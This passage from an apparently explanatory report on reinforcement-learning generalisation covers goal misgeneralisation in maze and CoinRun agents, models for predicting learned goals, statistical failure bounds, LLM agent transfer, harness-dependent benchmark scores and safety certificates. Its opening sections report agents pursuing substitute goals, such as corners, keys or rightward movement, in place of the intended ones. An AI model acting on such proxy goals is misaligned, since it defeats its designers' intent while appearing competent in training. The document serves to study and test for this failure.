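The change was harder in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and in test mazes the agent went to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions gave better results, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

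In another maze experiment, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line, and the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward was consistent with either goal.

The substitute goal need not match the intended one perfectly in training. In a game called Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

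### Failures in other settings

Shah and colleagues collected further cases, including one with a language model that had no reinforcement learning.

| Setting | Training | Test | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsters and apples | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Episodes of 200 steps | Keeps collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and gets fewer apples |
| Arithmetic by a language model | Ten examples in the prompt, each with two unknown variables | No unknown variables | Asks "What's 6?" before answering 6 + 2 |
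| Visiting coloured spheres | A partner that visits them in the right order | A partner that visits them in a wrong order | Follows the partner and collects penalties |

In the first case, the agent itself creates the new conditions by destroying the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

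In the spheres case, a competent agent can do much worse than an incompetent one. When the researchers turned the agent's picture upside down, it got stuck, which usually earns a reward of 0 or 1. With the misleading partner, the agent navigated well but scored far worse than random play, even though it could observe the penalties. Clipping scores at 0 would hide this difference.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The spheres case is stronger evidence because the agent came from an earlier project that was not designed to produce the failure.

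### Two definitions

Both research groups define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, but they draw the line in different places. For Langosco and colleagues, it occurs when an agent's test return is low and its behaviour is better explained by a goal than by a fixed rule for reacting to observations. They compare two probabilities of the agent's path τ:

p_goal(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_rule(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

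Here R is a possible reward function, d is a possible rule, and η gives the probability of each before anyone sees the path. The agent counts as goal-directed if p_goal is larger on average.

The researchers checked this definition on scripted paths through a grid. A path to the goal's old position and a path to its new position each had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed. For a policy that moved at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The measure therefore separates lost skill from goal-directed behaviour, but a tester also needs the return to tell whether the agent pursued the intended goal.

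Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable of a task if it can perform well after much less tuning than it would take to learn the task from scratch. Suppose a tester puts the coin on a high ledge that the agent could not learn to reach without lengthy training. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability.

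### Predicting goals from training history

These experiments show that an agent can learn a substitute goal, but they do not show which one it will learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained on one goal or on two in succession.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through 8 × 8 mazes towards an object such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible goals. They first trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of all 12 further on each of the eight red and black goals, which produced 12 + 96 = 108 agents. Another 190 agents had a second, worthless object in the maze during at least some of their training, bringing the total to 298.

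For the test, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training gave the agents no reason to choose consistently, but they mostly did. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

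Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the relative influence of shape and colour depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Colour also mattered more than shape in the earlier maze experiment with the yellow gem, so a tester cannot assume that shape will always have more influence.

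Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the result considerably.

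### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, called latent policy gradients, simulates how training changes ten hidden numbers instead of the millions of parameters in an agent's network. The value of an object x is

v(x) = φ(x) · Sw

where φ(x) lists the object's colour and shape, w contains the ten hidden numbers, and the matrix S describes how easily an agent learns about each feature and confuses it with others. When objects a and b are present, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

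p(a) = e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. For each stage of training, the method adjusts w in small steps to increase

J = p + λh(p)

where p is the probability of reaching the training goal and h(p) measures how uncertain that outcome is. The second term stops p from approaching 1. Without a worthless object in the maze, the adjustment ends when the goal's value reaches 1/λ.

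This explains why a shared feature slows learning about a new one. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and none affects another, all values start at zero, and training stops when the goal's value is 1. The results are:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

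After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training on the red cross adds the missing 0.5, with red and cross each gaining 0.25, and leaves the diamond's value unchanged. With a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features would end at 0.5 in either order. Brown and Young likewise found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

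The researchers fitted the full method's 57 parameters to the observed choices of many agents, then compared its predictions with those of simpler methods. The table gives the average prediction error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), where 0 is perfect.

| Method | New training histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without worthless objects, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
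| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method predicts much better than chance, even for kinds of training left out of the fitting. Knowing about earlier stages helps a good deal, but their order adds little on average. Brown and Young report that the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when they excluded the outcome of reaching neither. Both percentages come from the data used for fitting, so they don't show how accurate the method would be for new agents.

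Each training history had only one random seed, although training runs can differ widely. All the agents used the same network design and learning algorithm, in mazes with very simple objects. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may fail for goals that depend on combinations of features. For now, the method can suggest which substitute goals to test for, but the tests are still necessary.

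### Tests that separate candidate goals

A tester can begin by listing everything that went together with reward in training. In CoinRun, this includes the coin, the wall at the end and movement to the right. The test then needs levels where these candidates lead to different behaviour:

| Level | Seeks the coin | Seeks the end wall | Keeps moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
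| Coin halfway, solid wall | Goes to the coin | Runs to the wall | Runs to the wall |
| Coin halfway, wall the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes through the wall |

Langosco and colleagues ran a test with such a wall. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the return still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. But the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. "Keep moving right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour better than "reach the wall", and moving the coin alone could not have shown this.

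The tester can calculate each episode's return under the intended reward and under each substitute. This needs no extra training, because the tester can apply every reward function to the same recorded behaviour. On a level that separates two goals, a low return under the intended reward and a high return under a substitute are evidence of goal misgeneralisation. If both are low, the agent may have lost its skill, or it may be pursuing a goal that none of the substitutes represents.

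A separate measure of skill helps testers decide whether an agent has lost its skill or is pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents died or got stuck on levels with the coin in its usual place. The levels with a moved coin should require similar jumps and have similar enemies. Otherwise, testers could mistake a drop in skill for a change of goal. Testers can also briefly train a copy of the agent on the intended task. If the copy improves much faster than a new agent, it probably already had most of the necessary skill.

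The levels that separate goals also need their own score, since an average over all levels can hide failures on a few. Training on an average has a similar weakness. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralisation can still occur when training approximately maximises expected return, because failures on rare levels barely reduce that return. It also shows that this cannot occur when training approximately minimises the largest expected regret, where regret is the best achievable return minus the agent's own. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but they did not always find a policy that met this objective.

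No list of candidate goals is complete. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour may depend on any of the many features of the world that stay fixed throughout training. A test that moves the coin but keeps the sky blue cannot detect whether the agent's behaviour depends on the colour of the sky.

### Does the agent really have a goal?

One objection is that the word "goal" overstates what these agents have learned. In an online post about the coin and maze experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues described "move right" as a substitute based on actions, not on a feature such as the coin. A habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles might explain the CoinRun results even if the agent has no goal.

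*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a small grid with lava and a goal that was always in the top right corner. The agent's policy was a decision tree that people can read. The agent appeared to have learned to reach the goal, but its tree showed that it had not learned how to get around the lava. It only kept an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall, and did not step into lava.

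Shah and colleagues reply that, by their definition, an agent has a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally or desires anything. Describing an agent this way is useful if it predicts what the agent will do in new situations, and the consistent preferences that Brown and Young report are evidence that such predictions can work.

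The reply is convincing when reaching the supposed goal requires different actions in different places. The agent that went to the upper right corner of new mazes had to find its way around walls, so a habit of moving up and right would not have been enough. The evidence that the agent has a goal is weaker in CoinRun, where the route nearly always leads right. Levels that require a long detour to the left would help test this, because an agent that seeks the end of the level should take the detour, while an agent with a habit of moving right should get stuck.

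The formal comparison between goals and rules can't fully settle whether an agent is pursuing a goal, because the result depends on which rules the tester considers. In the grid experiment of Langosco and colleagues, a rule could respond only to the type of cell in front of the agent. A richer set of rules might explain some of the same paths without a goal. The researchers also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and that sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals are hard to choose.

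## From a test score to a claim about deployment

Suppose an agent completes all 1,000 tasks in a zero-shot test, and its developer wants to estimate how often it will fail in use. An agent that fails on one task in 10,000 would pass this test about nine times in ten, so a perfect score doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. It does limit how high the rate can plausibly be, provided the tester chose the tasks in the right way.

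### No failures in a thousand tasks

If an agent fails on a share f of all tasks and the tester draws n of them independently, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 tasks, the bound is 0.3%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. The bound is therefore called a 95% upper bound, but the 95% describes the method, which gives a bound below the true rate in at most one test in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular agent's rate is below 0.3%, which would also depend on how good such agents usually are.

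Each failure raises the bound, to about 4.7/n after one and 10.5/n after five. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the agent would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a failure. With four tasks, as in the table of three agents, a perfect record gives a bound of 53%.

The formula also assumes that the developer did not pick the agent because of its result on this test. Suppose 20 agents all have a failure rate of 0.3%. Each has about a 5% chance of a perfect record, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. A developer who tests all 20 and publishes the best result should use a bound of about 6/n instead.

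### A different mix of tasks in use

The bound of 3/n applies to tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. Let p(c) be the probability of a task with context c in the test, q(c) its probability in deployment, and f(c) the agent's chance of failing on it. If q(c) is never more than k times p(c), then

deployment failure rate = Σ q(c)·f(c) ≤ k · Σ p(c)·f(c)

The sum on the right is the failure rate on test tasks, so its bound is multiplied by k. With 1,000 tasks and k = 20, the bound rises from 0.3% to 6%.

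A driving agent that always crashes in fog could still pass a test of 1,000 drives without a failure. If 0.3% of the test generator's drives are foggy, there is a 5% chance that the test includes no fog at all. In a region where 6% of drives are foggy, the same agent would crash on 6% of its drives.

The accuracy of the factor k depends on how the tasks are classified. If the foggy drives in the test are all on empty roads and those in deployment are in heavy traffic, comparing only the amount of fog gives a k that is far too small. A tester who knows the deployment mix can avoid using k by drawing the test tasks in the same proportions. k is most useful when the tester knows the mix only roughly, or when several buyers have different mixes.

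For tasks that the test could not produce, p(c) is zero and no finite k exists. If such tasks make up a share u of deployment, the agent might fail on all of them, so the overall bound is

3k/n + u

If u is 2%, the 6% in the example becomes 8%. More testing reduces only the first term. Testing an agent on a million ten-by-ten mazes would not bound its failure rate in twenty-by-twenty ones, so any claim about the larger mazes has to rest on other evidence, such as how well similar agents have performed after similar changes.

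### What counts as one task

The n in these formulas is the number of independent tasks, which can be much smaller than the number of episodes. Agent C escapes every time in Task 2 of the table. If Task 2 is a single maze, 1,000 escapes put an upper bound of 0.3% on C's failure rate in that maze. But they count as only one success in a sample of mazes, so the upper bound on the share of mazes where C fails is 95%.

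Many tests fall between these extremes. Suppose a tester uses ten floor plans with 100 starting positions each. If success depends entirely on the floor plan, the first result on each plan determines the other 99. The sample is then effectively ten tasks instead of 1,000, and a perfect record gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. If the starting position also matters, the bound is between 0.3% and 26%. Resampling whole families, as described earlier for averages, deals with the same problem.

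Tasks can also be connected, less obviously, by coming from the same generator. If the levels are independent samples of what that generator produces, the bound of 3/n holds for its future levels. But they all share whatever the generator never varies, such as the width of the doors. An agent that relies on wide doors may pass all 1,000 tests and fail in every building with narrow ones. For predicting performance on levels from other sources, the tester effectively has a sample of one generator.

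### A mean of 0.99

These bounds require a count of failures, which a mean score does not provide. An agent with a mean of 0.99 might score 0.99 on every task, or 1 on 99% of them and 0 on the rest.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a mean of m does set a limit. The share of tasks with a score of s or less is at most

(1 − m) / (1 − s)

If normalised scores lie between 0 and 1, an agent with a mean of 0.99 can score 0 on at most 1% of the test tasks, and 0.5 or less on at most 2%. These limits don't hold if scores can exceed 1, because an agent could then score 1.98 on half of the tasks and 0 on the other half. An agent that fails completely on 1% of test tasks can fail completely on 20% of deployment tasks if k is 20. The tail measures described earlier would reveal this weakness, but a reader can't calculate them from the mean.

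### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Sampling gives no bound outside the test distribution, so the available evidence comes from experiments on how far trained skills carry over. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and five text environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game), AlfWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (moving through a grid). They trained each agent by reinforcement learning in one environment, then tested it in all five, with eight attempts per task.

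The agents improved by 14.9 to 78.6 points out of 100 in the environments they had trained in. In the other four, the smaller model gained 3.32 points on average and the larger one gained 3.44. The table shows the changes behind the larger model's average, with the training environment's result in brackets.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
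| WebShop | (+57.9) | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | (+14.9) | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | (+47.3) | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | (+65.4) | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | (+21.8) |

Few of the 20 unseen results are close to the average of 3.44. Five are losses, and the gains on BabyAI make up 62% of the sum. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average would fall to 1.65. On average, training in other environments slightly lowered scores on AlfWorld and SearchQA. The average also gives a point the same weight in every environment, although WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit and the other three reward only success.

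The smaller model has seven losses, so 12 of the 40 unseen results are losses. In six of the 20 combinations of training and test environment, one model gains and the other loses. For example, training in BabyAI and testing in WebShop gave the smaller model its largest gain, 13.1 points, and the larger model its largest loss, from 28.6 to 10.3. Someone with an online shop who relied on the average would have expected a small improvement with either model.

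Xi and colleagues attribute the larger model's drop in performance to the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. In their account, the agent came to depend on this list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it. This can be at most part of the explanation, because the smaller model trained with the same list and improved. The study gives a single figure for each combination, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

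Skills carried over much better within one environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The contrast suggests that a new interface is a greater obstacle than a harder task, at least for these agents. All five environments were public before the models appeared, so "unseen" here means only that the agents did not see them during reinforcement learning.

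The study also supports the earlier point that an agent will probably need to be checked again after every update. After training in TextCraft, the larger model scored 38.3 on WebShop. Further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0, below the score of the original model.

### Robots, new rooms and new objects

Korniak and colleagues' robot experiments, described earlier, started with a policy that succeeded about 30% of the time. The largest gains from further training were greater in new surroundings than on new objects. The researchers varied the surroundings and the objects independently to find out which kind of training variety produced which gain.

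Training with one object in up to 16 kitchen scenes helped the robot pick up that object in new scenes, but did little for new objects. Training with more objects, each in a single scene, eventually helped with both. New objects often require a different grip, whereas a new scene mostly changes what the camera sees. Similarity between the training and test objects also mattered. With methods that estimate the value of actions, an agent trained to pick up a spatula did better with a knife than one trained to pick up a box.

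Choosing an agent by its results on one kind of change can even mean picking the worse one for another. In one comparison, the researchers trained the policy to imitate its own successful attempts on 64 tasks, adjusting either the whole network or only the part that produces the movements. Adjusting the whole network gave success rates more than 12 points higher, both on the training tasks and in new scenes. But on new objects it left the robot 10.6 points below the original policy, while the more limited adjustment left it 2.2 points below.

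The gains disappeared when the test tasks were less closely related to the training tasks. On LIBERO, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, new tasks often differ in movements and goals as well as surroundings. Training on up to 64 of its tasks did not improve performance on new ones. Korniak and colleagues state that the training and test tasks need to be related, and regard generalisation to arbitrary tasks as unrealistic. Their results support a claim such as "copes with the same objects in new simulated kitchens", but not the broader claim that the robot copes with new tasks. All these experiments took place in simulation, so a claim about physical robots would require a separate test.

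### Choosing an algorithm by its training results

Developers often have only training results when they choose a learning algorithm. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) examined how misleading those results can be. They trained agents on five simulated control tasks and then tested them with noise in their observations or actions, with fluctuating physics, or with altered physical parameters that stayed fixed for a whole episode. Each result comes from 12 training runs and 20 test episodes per run.

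The following returns are for a two-legged walking robot with noise added to its actions. One group of agents trained without noise and the other at a noise level of 0.2.

| Noise in the test | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,679 | 3,597 |
| 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |

Agents trained without noise had a higher average return during training (3,129) than agents trained with it (2,695), but under the strongest noise they earned less than half as much. Training with variation did not help with every change, however. Varied physics in training gave the walking robot no clear benefit when its physical parameters changed in the test.

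To see whether this was a general pattern, Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO. For each combination of the five tasks and four kinds of disturbance, they calculated the correlation between a variant's training return and its total test return over a range of disturbance levels. Of the 20 correlations, 18 were negative, the strongest at −0.95. When PPO was trained on the walking robot, training and test performance rose together at first, but test performance then declined as training continued.

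The evidence for a general rule is weaker than the count of 18 suggests. With seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only three of the 20 are that strong. Several variants were also meant to make agents more robust, for example by using a smaller network, so some loss of training performance was to be expected. The results do show that the ranking in training can be the reverse of the ranking under disturbance, so training returns are an unsafe basis for the choice.

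### One model, two scores

A language model's result depends on the software around the model, called a harness, as well as on the tasks. The harness passes observations to the model, carries out its chosen actions and determines how much of its earlier steps it can see. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, illustrates the harness's effect. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment.

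On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the benchmark's semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its internal reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

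| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same effort setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

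These percentages are scores on the benchmark's measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, which compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. They are not the share of games completed. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Although people can solve every game, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

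Very different agents can get the same score on such a measure. In a simplified version, each level's score is the human number of actions divided by the agent's, capped at 1, and an unfinished level scores 0. The tester averages the levels within each game, then averages the games. An agent that completes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 50%. So does an agent that matches people on half of the levels in every game and never completes the others. Averaging within games first also gives a level more weight if its game has fewer levels. A buyer who needs the work finished, however slowly, therefore also needs completion rates.

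OpenAI had already tested the effect of the harness on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every step from only its past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a high score for its own model, but the results that ARC Prize later published for Astra are consistent with this finding.

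Comparing models tested on different harnesses produces misleading claims of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Someone deploying an agent needs a result from the harness they will use. In effect, the agent is the model and its harness together, because changing which parts of its history the model receives can change its actions even if its parameters stay the same. Neither score bounds the failure rate in ordinary work. ARC Prize notes that the games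 have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### What a certificate guarantees

Mathematical proof can also support claims about an agent's behaviour. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) applies it to families of tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, such as a collision. The tasks form a sequence that follows a fixed rule. For instance, a car's starting point and goal might both move one unit to the left with each new task.

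A certificate is a function C that assigns a number to every state s in every task i. It has to meet four conditions on a set of demonstrations, which are recorded paths through the tasks:

1. C is never negative at a safe state on a demonstration.
2. Until the goal, C falls by more than a fixed amount ε at every step and does not drop below zero.
3. C is lower in each task than in the one before.
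4. C is negative at every unsafe state.

If such a function exists, every demonstration reaches its goal safely. Suppose C is 10 at the start and ε is 0.5. Since C falls by more than 0.5 per step and can't drop below zero before the goal, the path must reach the goal within 20 steps. It can't pass through an unsafe state on the way, because C would be negative there.

The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that an agent can never leave an unsafe state. Its conclusion covers only the demonstrations, whose success an observer could check directly by seeing where each path ends. The theorem on its own therefore gives no guarantee for a new task or a new agent.

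To evaluate agents on new tasks, Subramanian and colleagues train a neural network to approximate a certificate. They run each agent on unseen tasks from the same sequence and count the states at which it violates the conditions. In the car experiments, agents trained on five tasks and were tested on 15 new ones. Across the simulated cars and robot arms, learning algorithms with a lower percentage of violations generally produced agents that solved more of the new tasks.

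This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of it follows from the scoring. Every step after a collision counts as a violation, so an agent that collides gets a high violation percentage. The network may also meet the four conditions only approximately, in which case the theorem does not apply. An agent can violate a learned certificate and still succeed, for example by taking a safe route unlike any in the demonstrations.

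The method also requires the tester to run the agent on new tasks, and the tester could then simply count how many it completes. Beyond that count, the certificate adds information about where the agent stopped making progress, which may help a developer find the cause of a failure.

Getting that information takes considerable work. The tester needs a planner that can already solve the first few tasks and examples of paths that end in unsafe states, and has to train a new certificate for each family of tasks. The tester can then use one certificate to compare many agents. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that good demonstrations may be unavailable in complex or poorly understood environments, where a guarantee about an agent's behaviour would be most valuable.
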